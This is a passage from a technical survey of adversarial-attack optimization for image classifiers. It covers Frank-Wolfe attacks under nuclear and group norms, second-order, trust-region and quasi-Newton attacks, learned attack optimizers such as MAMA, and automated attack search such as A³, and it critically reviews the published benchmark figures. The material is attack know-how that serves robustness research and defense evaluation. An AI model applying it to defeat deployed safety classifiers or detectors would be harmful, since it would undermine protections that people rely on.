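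The results on ResNet-50 are harder to interpret because Homotopy-Attack, SAIF's strongest rival on Inception v3, scored 0.00% in every setting, even those where it had succeeded on every image on Inception v3. A failure in the code or settings seems more likely than a real weakness of that size. SAIF was still well ahead of GreedyFool, which did run on both networks. These comparisons measure success under a limit that PGD does not normally handle, so they provide little evidence about whether Frank-Wolfe is the better optimizer.

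### Nuclear and group norms

Frank-Wolfe has a clearer computational advantage when projecting onto the constraint set is slow, as it is when the nuclear norm is limited. A color channel of the perturbation can be treated as a matrix and written as a weighted sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row. The nuclear norm is the sum of the weights, called singular values. Limiting it favors perturbations made of a few patterns, which tend to look like blur.

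The LMO returns ε times the single strongest pattern in the gradient, and a fast iterative method can compute that alone. Projection needs the full decomposition at every step. (Wasserstein limits also have a fast LMO, which a later section covers.)

*Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) used this nuclear set to attack networks. On a ResNet-18 adversarially trained for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.95% under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (average L2 length of the perturbations 1.68), 44.28% under the nuclear attack with a limit of 1 (1.38), and 3.06% with a limit of 3 (3.37). The near-zero accuracy at the larger limit came from perturbations twice as long as PGD's. At the smaller limit, the nuclear attack reduced accuracy more than PGD did with shorter perturbations, which shows that training against L-infinity changes leaves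 a model weak against other kinds of change. These results can't be used to compare optimizers, because the paper didn't run PGD on the nuclear set.

They also attacked networks certified against L2 perturbations, and the results give reason for caution about the numbers. A matrix's nuclear norm is never smaller than its L2 norm, so an L2 certificate at 0.5 covers every perturbation with nuclear norm up to 0.5. Accuracy under the attack should therefore never be lower than the certified accuracy, but it was lower in four of nine cases, for instance 38.37% against 39.94% on ResNet-18. The two figures probably come from different images, pixel scales or random draws.

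A group norm restricts the change to chosen regions of the image, such as the main object. Kazemi and colleagues divide the image into groups of pixels and limit the sum of the groups' nuclear norms. Each Frank-Wolfe step adds one pattern in one group. Weights on the groups can allow larger changes in busy parts of the image, where people would notice them less.

The linearized loss rises most in the group whose gradient has the largest singular value, but the published formula picks the group whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm. If one group's gradient has singular values 3 and 3 and another's has 5 and 0, the published formula picks the first group and raises the linearized loss by 3ε, while the exact LMO picks the second and raises it by 5ε. Reimplementations should select the group by largest singular value, because the convergence theory assumes an exact LMO.

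## Second-order and quasi-Newton attacks

PGD and Frank-Wolfe attacks treat the loss as linear at each step. Second-order attacks also use its curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the image changes. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, describes this curvature. With it, an attacker can model the rise in loss near the current image as

Q(δ) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

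where g is the gradient. A quasi-Newton method approximates H from gradients it has already computed. Curvature can make each step more effective, but measuring it takes extra gradient evaluations, and PGD often does as well by spending them on more steps.

### The L-BFGS attack of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to adversarial examples with their 2013 paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and they found them with a quasi-Newton method. They chose a wrong class t and looked for the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that made the network return t. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they minimized

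c‖δ‖₂ + CE(x + δ, t)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The second term is the cross-entropy computed as if t were the true label, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in t.

The weight c sets how heavily the attack penalizes length. If c is too large, the perturbation is short but doesn't change the label. If it is too small, the label changes but the perturbation is longer than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

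Their optimizer was box-constrained L-BFGS. After each step, L-BFGS stores the change s in the image and the change y in the gradient. For a quadratic function y = Hs, so each pair shows how H acts in one direction. The method keeps only the last few pairs and uses them to multiply the gradient by an approximate inverse of H, without ever storing a matrix. (The conjugate-gradient attack ACG also uses y, but only from the latest step.)

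Sign methods replaced L-BFGS mainly because they take far less computation. If each L-BFGS run needs 50 gradient evaluations and the search tries ten values of c, the attack uses 500 per image, whereas FGSM uses one. That difference makes L-BFGS impractical for adversarial training. L-BFGS also looks for the smallest perturbation in L2 norm, while a typical evaluation tests whether any perturbation within a fixed L-infinity limit causes an error. A sign step suits that test because it changes every pixel by the full limit.

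### The Hessian of cross-entropy

Networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear: the space of images divides into regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the pixels, z = Jx + b. Row k of J is the gradient of the logit for class k. Let p be the list of class probabilities and e_y the list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Differentiating cross-entropy with respect to the logits gives p − e_y, and differentiating again gives

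S = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. Because z is linear in x, the chain rule adds only a factor of J on each side:

g = Jᵀ(p − e_y) and H = JᵀSJ.

For any perturbation δ, let u = Jδ be the resulting changes in the logits. Then

δᵀHδ = Σ pₖuₖ² − (Σ pₖuₖ)²,

which is the variance of the logit changes when class k has probability pₖ. A variance is never negative, so H is positive semidefinite and the loss is convex within each region. If every logit rises by the same amount the variance is zero, so H has rank at most K − 1 for K classes. On CIFAR-10, the loss curves in at most nine of the 3,072 pixel directions.

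Within a region where the logits are linear, cross-entropy with two classes curves only along its gradient. It is an increasing function of one linear quantity, the gap between the two logits, so curvature can't improve on the gradient's direction. Curvature can help only with three or more classes, where the best direction may favor a different rival class as the perturbation grows.

The margin loss is linear within each region as long as the wrong class with the highest logit stays the same, so its Hessian there is zero.

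### Why a Newton step goes the wrong way

Newton's method jumps to the point where the derivative of Q is zero, which is δ = −H⁻¹g. When H is positive semidefinite, that point is a minimum of Q, and an attacker who wants to raise the loss should avoid it. The formulas above show where the step leads. Since Se_y = p_y(e_y − p), the equation Hδ = −g holds when

Jδ = e_y / p_y.

The Newton step raises the true class's logit by 1/p_y and does not change the others. For an image that the model labels correctly with probability 0.5, the step raises the true logit by 2, which makes the model more confident in the right answer.

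Szegedy and colleagues minimize the loss for a wrong class t, so a Newton step points in the right direction. The step raises the logit of t by 1/p_t, where p_t is the probability the classifier gives t. If p_t starts at 0.01, the step would raise the logit by 100, far beyond the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate, so practical methods shorten it.

### The best perturbation within a ball

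An untargeted attacker should instead maximize Q over perturbations of length at most ε. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the optimality condition. A perturbation δ of length ε is a global maximum exactly when some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

(λI − H)δ = g, with λ at least as large as the largest eigenvalue of H,

where I is the identity matrix. Rearranged, the equation says that λδ = g + Hδ. The right side is the gradient of Q at δ, so the best perturbation points in the same direction as the gradient at its own end.

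For g = (1, 0.1), H = diag(0, 4) and ε = 1, the first direction has the larger slope, but only the second curves upward. The condition gives λ = 4.103 and δ = (0.244, 0.970), where Q = 2.22. One gradient step rescaled to length 1 gives only Q = 1.02. The table shows the results when the attack repeatedly computes the gradient at the current point, (1, 0.1 + 4δ₂), and rescales it to length 1 to get the next δ.

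| Step | Perturbation | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.995, 0.100) | 1.02 |
| 2 | (0.895, 0.446) | 1.34 |
| 3 | (0.469, 0.883) | 2.12 |
| 4 | (0.265, 0.964) | 2.22 |

Repeated gradient steps find the curved direction without computing H, because the gradient changes as the perturbation changes. These steps are PGD under an L2 limit with a very large step size, and they never lower Q when Q is convex. Computing H therefore helps most when an attack can take only one or two steps.

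The repeated steps can stall if the gradient has no component in the curved direction. With g = (1, 0), they stay at (1, 0), where Q = 1, while the best value is about 2.1. Checking the eigenvalue condition detects the stall, since λ is 1 there and the largest eigenvalue is 4. A random start usually fixes it, because a small nonzero second coordinate grows about fourfold per step.

Under an L-infinity limit, a convex Q reaches its maximum at a corner of the perturbation set. No simple condition identifies the best corner, so attacks must approximate it.

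### Hessian-vector products

The full Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 9.4 million entries, but most methods only need H times some vector v. There are two ways to compute this product:

- **Exactly.** Differentiate g·v with respect to the image. According to Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, this takes one forward and two backward passes.
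- **By finite differences.** Compute [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)]/h for a probe size h. This takes one gradient evaluation beyond the one at x.

An attack can approximate the best perturbation by searching a Krylov subspace, the set of linear combinations of g, Hg, H²g and so on. Each added vector requires one more Hessian-vector product.

The two methods can give different results on a ReLU network. An exact product measures curvature only within the current linear region, while a large probe crosses kinks between regions and measures average curvature over a distance. That average can be negative even though H is positive semidefinite in every region.

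Some query-only attacks instead estimate how the decision boundary curves and use that to choose their next queries.

### The trust-region attack

*Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard optimization method that limits each step to a radius around the current point and adjusts that radius according to how accurate a local approximation of the objective is. The attack searches for a small perturbation that changes the label, without a fixed ε. Its objective is based on the gap between the logits of the true class and one other class.

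1. Pick the rival whose decision boundary is nearest, estimated as the logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient.
2. Find the step within the current radius that most reduces the gap according to the local model.
3. Take the step and divide the actual change in the gap by the predicted change.
4. If the ratio exceeds 0.9, enlarge the radius. If it is below 0.5, shrink it. Otherwise, leave it alone.
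5. Stop once the label changes, and otherwise return to step 2.

On ReLU networks the logit gap has zero Hessian, so the local model is linear. The step is then a rescaled gradient or sign step, and the trust region acts as an adaptive step size.

The baselines were DeepFool, which repeatedly steps to the nearest boundary of a linearized classifier; the CW attack, which keeps the penalized form of 2013 but uses the margin loss; and iterative FGSM. All the models were undefended. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average L2 perturbation was 0.14% of the image's L2 norm for the trust-region attack, 0.17% for DeepFool and 0.19% for CW. The largest perturbation was 1.1% for CW and 2.3% for the trust-region attack. The trust-region attack's main gain was speed, as it took 1.02 seconds per image compared with 27.04 for CW.

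The comparison required every attack to bring accuracy below 0.1%, so it measures perturbation size and time but can't show whether an attack finds errors that PGD misses. Adapting the radius did not improve the perturbations much. A fixed radius, which Yao and colleagues tuned by hand, did about as well on average and had a lower worst case on the ResNet-50 (1.5%), but the adaptive version needs no tuning.

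They ran the second-order version on two CIFAR-10 networks that use Swish, a smooth replacement for ReLU. The next table shows the accuracy under attack of the network modeled on AlexNet, which had 76.6% clean accuracy.

| Iterations | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.51% | 50.96% |
| 2 | 28.17% | 26.97% |
| 3 | 12.45% | 10.73% |
| 4 | 5.53% | 4.11% |
| 10 | 0.46% | 0.44% |

The second-order attack did better than the first-order attack at each iteration count, but each of its iterations needs at least one Hessian-vector product on top of the gradient. On both networks, the first-order attack with one more iteration beat the second-order attack for every count from one to nine, so the second-order attack was worse for the same amount of computation.

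### The stochastic second-order attack

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argued that adversarial training can flatten the loss around each image until the gradient nearly vanishes. If g = 0, then Q(δ) = ½δᵀHδ, and the best L2 perturbation follows the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Multiplying a random vector d by H turns it toward that eigenvector. The finite-difference estimate of Hd is then ∇L(x + ξd)/ξ for a small probe size ξ, so the attack steps along the gradient at a randomly shifted image. To reduce noise, it averages this gradient over many Gaussian shifts, rescales the result to length 1 and projects as PGD does.

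The averaging removes the second-order term. On a quadratic loss, the gradient at x + d is g + Hd, and Hd averages to zero because d does, leaving the ordinary gradient g. On other losses, the attack follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, the same gradient that NES estimates from queries, so it is better described as PGD on a smoothed loss.

Li and colleagues compared it with PGD on MNIST networks. The figures below are the accuracies of networks trained on L-infinity perturbations of at most 0.3.

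| Training | Attack limit | PGD | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | L2, 4.0 | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | L-infinity, 0.3 | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| TRADES | L2, 4.0 | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| TRADES | L-infinity, 0.3 | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Examples from other networks | L2, 4.0 | 65.3% | 65.8% |

The L2 gaps on the first and third rows are very large, but they look like a result of gradient masking, which Square Attack also revealed under an L2 limit on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The PGD baseline may also have been weak. As printed, its update multiplies the raw gradient by a step size, while the second-order attack rescales the gradient first. A step based on the raw gradient barely changes the image where the loss is flat, and the gradients on the TRADES network were much smaller than those on an undefended one.

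Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. They suggest that adversarial training rarely flattens the loss as thoroughly on that dataset because its images have more dimensions.

### The Hessian-free attack

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, reported the strongest results for a second-order attack on adversarially trained models. Their attack, SOAE, approximates H⁻¹g in a Krylov subspace and steps in that direction. Setting the derivative of Q to zero gives −H⁻¹g, but their formula drops the minus sign. When H is positive semidefinite, −H⁻¹g points toward the minimum, so dropping the sign makes the attack step directly away from it and raise the loss.

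However, it does not maximize Q. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides each component of the gradient by its curvature, which shrinks the step most in the directions where the loss curves upward most. With g = (1, 0.1) and H = diag(0.5, 4), H⁻¹g is (2, 0.025), almost entirely in the first direction, but the perturbation of length 1 that maximizes Q is about (0.28, 0.96), mostly in the second.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks. ASOD, an attack by Li and colleagues, is probably the one in the previous section or a close variant. SOAR and SCORPIO (described below) are training methods based on a quadratic model of the loss.

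| Trained with | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | ASOD | SOAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.86% | 40.59% | 40.32% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 45.38% | 41.34% | 43.49% | 40.26% |
| SCORPIO | 49.56% | 39.27% | 46.82% | 38.75% |
| SOAR | 56.06% | 19.66% | 45.08% | 35.45% |
| SOAE examples | 54.72% | 45.98% | 47.73% | 49.27% |

SOAE reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 points more than AutoAttack on the first three networks, but AutoAttack was ahead by almost 16 points on the SOAR network and by 3 points on the network trained with SOAE itself. ASOD beat AutoAttack only on the PGD-trained network, by 0.3 points. SOAE had a much larger lead on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where it reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 40.31%, compared with 48.66% for AutoAttack.

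If these results hold up, SOAE would be worth adding to AutoAttack. Several details suggest waiting for an independent test:

- The PGD-trained MNIST ResNet-18 had 86.34% clean accuracy and 49.10% under AutoAttack at a stated limit of 8/255. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 88% at a limit nearly ten times as large.
- Qian and colleagues list a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 74.7 decibels for FGSM images on CIFAR-10. Moving every pixel value by 8/255 gives about 30.
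- Inside one linear region, g and every product Hv are combinations of nine vectors at most for a ten-class network, so the Krylov subspace can't have more than nine dimensions. At the recommended settings, SOAE used 65 to 117 on CIFAR-10.

The last discrepancy probably comes from the finite differences. Qian and colleagues recommend a probe size of at most 10⁻⁵. A probe of 10⁻⁵ along a unit vector changes a typical CIFAR-10 pixel value by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is only three times the gap between neighboring single-precision numbers near 0.5, so rounding error could account for much of the measured curvature.

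They also report that SOAE needs fewer than four iterations to match PGD with 7 or 20 iterations. Each Krylov dimension takes another gradient evaluation, so four iterations at 65 dimensions use more than 260 evaluations. Elsewhere they say that 15 dimensions are enough for small images, which would still mean about 60 evaluations.

### Training on a quadratic model

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used the quadratic model for training. Their method, SCORPIO, runs a few Frank-Wolfe steps on Q to find a perturbation v, then adds the penalty r·[L(x + v) − L(x)] to the training loss, where r is a weight. They argued that v should be nearly as damaging as the true worst case when the loss is smooth. Their theorem bounds the difference between the two losses by

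2ε‖g‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3,

where M limits the third derivatives. The bound is looser than necessary. If v really maximizes Q, the true worst case can't have a higher Q, so the first two terms drop out and only ε³M/3 remains. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose kinks have no third derivative.

The gradient of Q at v is g + Hv, which they estimated as

g + [∇L(x + hv) − g]/h.

With h = 1, the two copies of g cancel and leave ∇L(x + v), the ordinary gradient at the perturbed image. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used h = 1.05 for their main L-infinity experiment on CIFAR-10, so the estimate was 95% the gradient at a perturbed image and 5% the gradient at the clean image. They also set r to 1.05, so adding the penalty to the clean loss gives 1.05·L(x + v) − 0.05·L(x), which is almost exactly adversarial training with a short Frank-Wolfe attack. They chose a large h deliberately, citing earlier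 work in which very local curvature produced less robust models.

SCORPIO with three steps uses four gradient evaluations per batch to find v. Under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255, its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 51.5% for adversarial training on ten-step PGD. The quadratic model Q was also used as an attack under L2 limits. Three steps on Q did as well as ten PGD steps or slightly better on robust networks, but much worse on an undefended one.

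Later results with AutoAttack were less favorable. Qian and colleagues found that the SCORPIO network was 6.7 points more accurate than the PGD-trained one under 20 PGD steps but 1.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The problem is more severe for SOAR, whose accuracy fell from 56.06% to 19.66%. Training on a local model of the loss can produce networks that look robust to PGD on cross-entropy but still have many adversarial examples.

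### Curvature as a step-size rule

A newer use of curvature requires almost no extra computation. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, use it to set the step size in single-step adversarial training, which is prone to catastrophic overfitting. Along the sign direction s = sign(g), the quadratic model of the loss is

L + α‖g‖₁ + ½α²·sᵀHs,

where α is the step size. If sᵀHs is negative, this peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(sᵀHs). Training supplies the missing curvature for free. It already computes a backward pass on the adversarial image to update the weights, and extending that pass to the pixels gives the gradient g′ there. Since g′ = g + αHs,

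α* = α / (1 − v), where v = s·g′/‖g‖₁.

If the gradient hasn't changed, v is 1 and the step can reach its limit, but v falls and the step gets shorter if the gradient has shrunk or turned back. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant 0.02, caps the step at 2ε and keeps a running average of v over batches. At ε = 8/255, the step stays at its cap until v falls below about 0.68, and shrinks to 0.02 (about 5/255) at v = 0. Each pixel value takes a random step between 0 and α*. The rule applies to the next batch because g′ isn't available in time for the current one.

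Inside one linear region, sᵀHs can't be negative, so v can't fall below 1. On a ReLU network, the drops in v that trigger shorter steps must therefore come from the kinks between regions. These kinks affect the gradient at the end of a full-length step but not the Hessian.

SORA uses two gradient evaluations per batch, the same as FGSM training. The table compares it with N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds stronger random noise, and with PGD training. The figures are the accuracy of PreActResNet-18 networks, a variant of ResNet-18, under AutoAttack at 8/255. PathMNIST is a set of microscope images of tissue.

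| Training | Gradient evaluations per batch | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 2 | 43.95% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 2 | 43.83% | 35.54% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 3 | 42.30% | 40.84% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 46.15% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its cap except in a few early batches, so the curvature rule had almost no effect and SORA only matched N-FGSM. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues found that removing the rule lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing only the random sampling left it at 45.35%.

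Each single-step method kept the same settings across datasets, which favors a method that adapts. After tuning, N-FGSM had 37.08% accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD, compared with 43.56% for SORA. On TinyImageNet with a WideResNet-28, SORA was less accurate than N-FGSM under AutoAttack (14.31% versus 16.58%), although it was 6 points more accurate on clean images.

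## Attack optimizers that are learned or searched for automatically

The attacks described so far all use hand-written update rules. The inner maximizations in an evaluation share a loss and a perturbation limit, and the networks are often similar, so an optimizer trained on many of these problems might find a better rule than the sign step. Another approach keeps the existing rules and has a program search for the best combination of attacks, losses and settings. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, both approaches typically lower robust accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points beyond AutoAttack. Automated search has improved on AutoAttack by much more against unusual defenses.

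### A trainable update rule

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (MAMA), replaced the sign step with the output of a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory between items. Theirs is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with two layers of 20 units. At step t, it takes the gradient ∇ₜ and the memory hₜ and returns a direction gₜ and a new memory:

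- [gₜ, hₜ₊₁] = m(∇ₜ, hₜ)
- δ ← P(δ + α·gₜ)

The LSTM runs separately on each pixel value, with the same weights but a separate memory for each. The number of weights doesn't depend on the image size, so an optimizer trained on CIFAR-10 also runs on ImageNet. A tanh function keeps each entry of gₜ between −1 and 1, so no pixel value moves further than in a sign step.

An update rule with memory can make progress where sign steps can't. On the ridge where sign steps got stuck in an earlier example, the gradients for a and b each alternate between −1.5 and 2.5. A rule that averages the last two gradients gets 0.5 for both and climbs the ridge, even though it treats a and b separately.

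Gradient-free attacks can also use learned components. Square Attack, for example, shrinks its squares on a fixed schedule, but a small network could learn when to shrink them.

### How MAMA learns

Training runs 20-step attacks on many images and models and adjusts the LSTM's weights φ to raise

J(φ) = Σₜ [L(x + δₜ, y) − λ‖gₜ − sign(∇ₜ)‖²],

averaged over images and models. The first term adds up the loss along the whole path, which rewards rules that raise it early. The second pulls the output toward the PGD direction, with λ = 0.1. Without this pull, training was slower and produced a weaker attack.

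The projection makes training harder because the gradients used to update φ must pass from later losses to earlier steps, back through the clipping after every step. Clipping has a derivative of zero for any pixel value that it cuts back to ±ε. Strong L-infinity attacks push most pixel values to that limit, so most of the gradient would vanish. Yang and colleagues therefore treated clipping as the identity function on the backward pass, an approximation called a straight-through estimator.

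To help the optimizer work on models it has not seen, they trained it on four defended models and repeated the following round:

1. Pick three models at random as the meta-train set and keep the fourth as the meta-test set.
2. Take a trial step that improves the optimizer on the meta-train models: φ′ = φ + β∇J_train(φ).
3. Measure J_test(φ′), the trial optimizer's performance on the fourth model.
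4. Update φ to raise J_train(φ) + J_test(φ′).

The last step favors changes that also help on a model not used to choose them. A simpler version, Basic Meta-Attack (BMA), leaves out the split and trains a new optimizer for each defended model.

### What the learned rule adds

Yang and colleagues first compared BMA with hand-written rules on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every attack used the margin loss and 20 steps of size 2/255. The figures are robust accuracy.

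| Adversarially trained model | PGD | Momentum | Adam | BMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 58.73% | 59.27% | 58.69% | 58.57% |
| Pre-training | 56.77% | 57.12% | 56.77% | 56.63% |
| Early stopping | 54.27% | 54.67% | 54.30% | 54.13% |
| FastAT | 46.69% | 47.33% | 46.69% | 46.54% |

BMA found adversarial examples for 14 to 16 more images out of 10,000 than PGD did. Repeated training runs differed by about one image, so the gain is real but small. Adding BMA to APGD with the DLR loss lowered accuracy by 0.15 to 0.49 percentage points after 20 steps and by 0.10 to 0.33 after 100.

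In the best-known result, all 12 CIFAR-10 models tested had lower accuracy under MAMA than under AutoAttack. MAMA also used output-diversified initialization (ODI) in that experiment. Before each restart, ODI draws a random weight for every logit and takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum. The restarts then begin from images that give different model outputs, whereas ordinary random starts may change the outputs very little.

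Yang and colleagues also ran ODI without the learned rule, which separates the effects of the two. In the next table, every attack except AutoAttack used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

| Model | PGD, margin loss | ODI alone | ODI and MAMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabeled data (used to train MAMA) | 60.61% | 59.65% | 59.50% | 59.53% |
| TRADES (used to train MAMA) | 53.95% | 53.09% | 53.02% | 53.09% |
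| Pre-training | 56.36% | 54.96% | 54.81% | 54.94% |
| Label smoothing | 54.44% | 52.72% | 52.60% | 53.00% |
| FastAT | 45.88% | 43.50% | 43.32% | 43.41% |

On all 12 models, ODI alone left accuracy 0.4 to 2.4 points lower than PGD with random starts did. The learned rule lowered it by a further 0.05 to 0.18 points, which put it 0.03 to 0.40 points below the accuracy under AutoAttack. ODI alone beat AutoAttack on only two models and tied on two. By Yang and colleagues' count, the full attack used 2,000 forward passes per image, compared with 7,400 for AutoAttack. Most of that reduction comes from ODI, which also used 2,000 passes.

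The evidence for transfer is weaker without ODI. In a 20-step test on models outside its training set, MAMA reduced accuracy to 56.74% on the pre-training model and 46.69% on FastAT, compared with 56.77% and 46.69% for PGD in the first table. If both experiments used the same loss, as the close match suggests, the transferred rule fooled three more images than PGD on the first model and tied with it on the second. With ODI and 100 steps, however, MAMA's results were within 0.03 percentage points of those from optimizers trained separately for each model.

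Yang and colleagues also ran the CIFAR-10 optimizer on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without retraining it. Combined with ODI, it left accuracy 0.00 to 0.05 points lower than AutoAttack did on five models.

### Learned attackers inside adversarial training

Adversarial training may be a better use for a learned optimizer, because it solves the inner maximization repeatedly for one network, and the optimizer only has to work on that network as it changes.

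Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, used an even smaller recurrent network. It keeps ten numbers of memory h for each pixel value and computes

- step = tanh(V·hₜ)
- hₜ₊₁ = tanh(U·gₜ + W·hₜ),

where gₜ is the gradient. U and V have 10 weights each and W has 100, for a total of 120. Xiong and Hsieh left out the usual constant terms because these would keep moving the image even at a maximum, where the gradient is zero. As printed, the formulas waste the first step, since the memory starts at zero. A reimplementation should compute the step from the updated memory.

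For each batch, the optimizer takes ten steps. Training then adjusts the optimizer's 120 weights to raise the loss over those steps, counting later steps more heavily, and adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss after the last step. The table shows a VGG-16 network's lowest accuracy under several attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with training time per epoch in parentheses.

| Training objective | PGD as inner attack | Learned inner attack |
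|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 40.75% (122 s) | 42.89% (269 s) |
| TRADES | 45.94% (189 s) | 47.23% (444 s) |

The learned attack improved robust accuracy by one to two points over PGD but took more than twice as long. Both methods used ten inner steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether PGD would have matched the gain if given the same amount of time. The tests used PGD, the CW attack and learned attacks but not AutoAttack.

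Against the network trained with PGD, the learned optimizer reduced accuracy to 41.07% after ten steps, compared with 42.32% for PGD. The learned optimizer reached 40.70% after 40 steps and PGD reached 40.75% after 100, so the learned optimizer's advantage is mainly in needing fewer steps. On the TRADES network, it reduced accuracy to 48.38%, while the CW attack, which uses a different loss and ran for 100 iterations, reduced it to 45.94%.

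*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation instead. Its attacker is a convolutional network that takes a whole image and its gradient and returns a whole perturbation, in one or two rounds. An epoch of CIFAR-10 training took 618 seconds with one round and 805 with two, compared with 1,311 for ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 22.06% after PGD training, 26.69% after training with the one-round attacker and 29.75% with the two-round attacker. The attacker needs the gradient, since a CIFAR-10 network trained against an attacker that received only the image had 0.01% robust accuracy.

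These networks were weaker attacks than a long PGD run. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the two-round attacker kept 52.71% accuracy against that attacker and 52.12% against 100-step PGD.

Jiang and colleagues' largest gain is also the most doubtful. When they added a learned attacker to Adversarial Interpolation, a training method described earlier, accuracy under a 100-iteration CW attack rose from 61.69% to 73.46%. But Gomes's tests showed that PGD badly overstates the robustness of the published version, so a higher score under PGD or CW may mean only that these attacks have more trouble finding the new network's adversarial examples.

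### Searching for a sequence of attacks

In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched for the best order in which to run existing attacks. Each attack starts from the image the previous one produced, and a projection keeps the total change within the limit. AutoAttack, by contrast, runs its attacks separately.

For L-infinity limits, the candidates were FGSM, PGD, momentum FGSM, the CW attack, MultiTargeted, SPSA and a step that does nothing. Each position in the sequence also had eight possible perturbation sizes and eight possible numbers of steps, giving 448 options per position, or about 90 million sequences of three attacks. A genetic algorithm searched these sequences in three GPU-days, using 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and a score that rewarded errors and penalized gradient evaluations. The sequence it found left 49.18% accuracy on the model used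 for the search, compared with 52.09% for a random search over 100 sequences, which took eight hours.

The best sequence ran MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25 and the CW attack for 125. MultiTargeted attacks each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 separately, so the sequence takes 9 × 50 + 9 × 25 + 125 = 800 gradient evaluations, compared with the 4,850 that Mao and colleagues counted for AutoAttack. The table gives robust accuracy when they reused this sequence on other models and when they searched again for each model.

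| Model | AutoAttack | Reused sequence | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 49.25% | 49.18% | 49.18% |
| Extra unlabeled data, CIFAR-10 | 59.53% | 59.45% | 59.38% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 41.44% | 40.87% | 40.69% |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet | 40.03% | 38.30% | 38.21% |

The CIFAR-10 gains are mostly about 0.1 points, as they were for MAMA. The ImageNet gain is 17 of the 1,000 test images. AutoAttack tries only nine of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a different choice of target classes could explain part of that gain.

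The search mostly chose losses and targets. It discarded FGSM and, according to Mao and colleagues, gained little from combining PGD with momentum FGSM, two attacks that increase the same loss in similar ways. The 2026 ensembles of Scionis and colleagues, described earlier, came from a related search, which used most of its budget on restarts.

### Searching for an attack on one defense

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool called A³ that tailors an attack to each defense. It searches over three things:

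- **The attack and its settings**, chosen from eight attacks including PGD, APGD, FAB, NES and Square Attack.
- **The loss**, including which classes to target and whether to use logits or probabilities.
- **Changes to the network**, such as removing a layer or replacing its backward pass with an approximation. A³ uses the changed network only to find perturbations and tests them on the original.

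A³ first picks the network change that most helps APGD. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one to work on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. To choose an attack, it tries 64 configurations on 100 images, then the best 16 on 200 images, then the best four of those on 400. That takes 64 × 100 + 16 × 200 + 4 × 400 = 11,200 single-image attacks, compared with 640,000 for running every configuration on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

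Yao and colleagues tested 24 CIFAR-10 defenses on a single graphics card. The table shows some of the results.

| Defense | AutoAttack | A³ | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading adversarially trained model | 62.80% | 62.79% | 761 min |
| Feature Scatter | 36.74% | 37.11% | 726 min |
| Adversarial training with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 900 min |
| JPEG compression and a layer that distorts the output | 15.27% | 5.24% | 746 min |
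| Detector that rejects suspicious images | 77.64% | 39.54% | 296 min |

A³ beat AutoAttack by 3 to 51 points on ten defenses. On the five leading adversarially trained models, its results ranged from 0.08 points better than AutoAttack's to 0.02 worse, and every attack it found was a version of APGD. The large gains came from removing layers, changing losses and using more computation on randomized models. They are good evidence for adapting an attack to the defense but little evidence on whether another optimizer beats PGD on the same loss.

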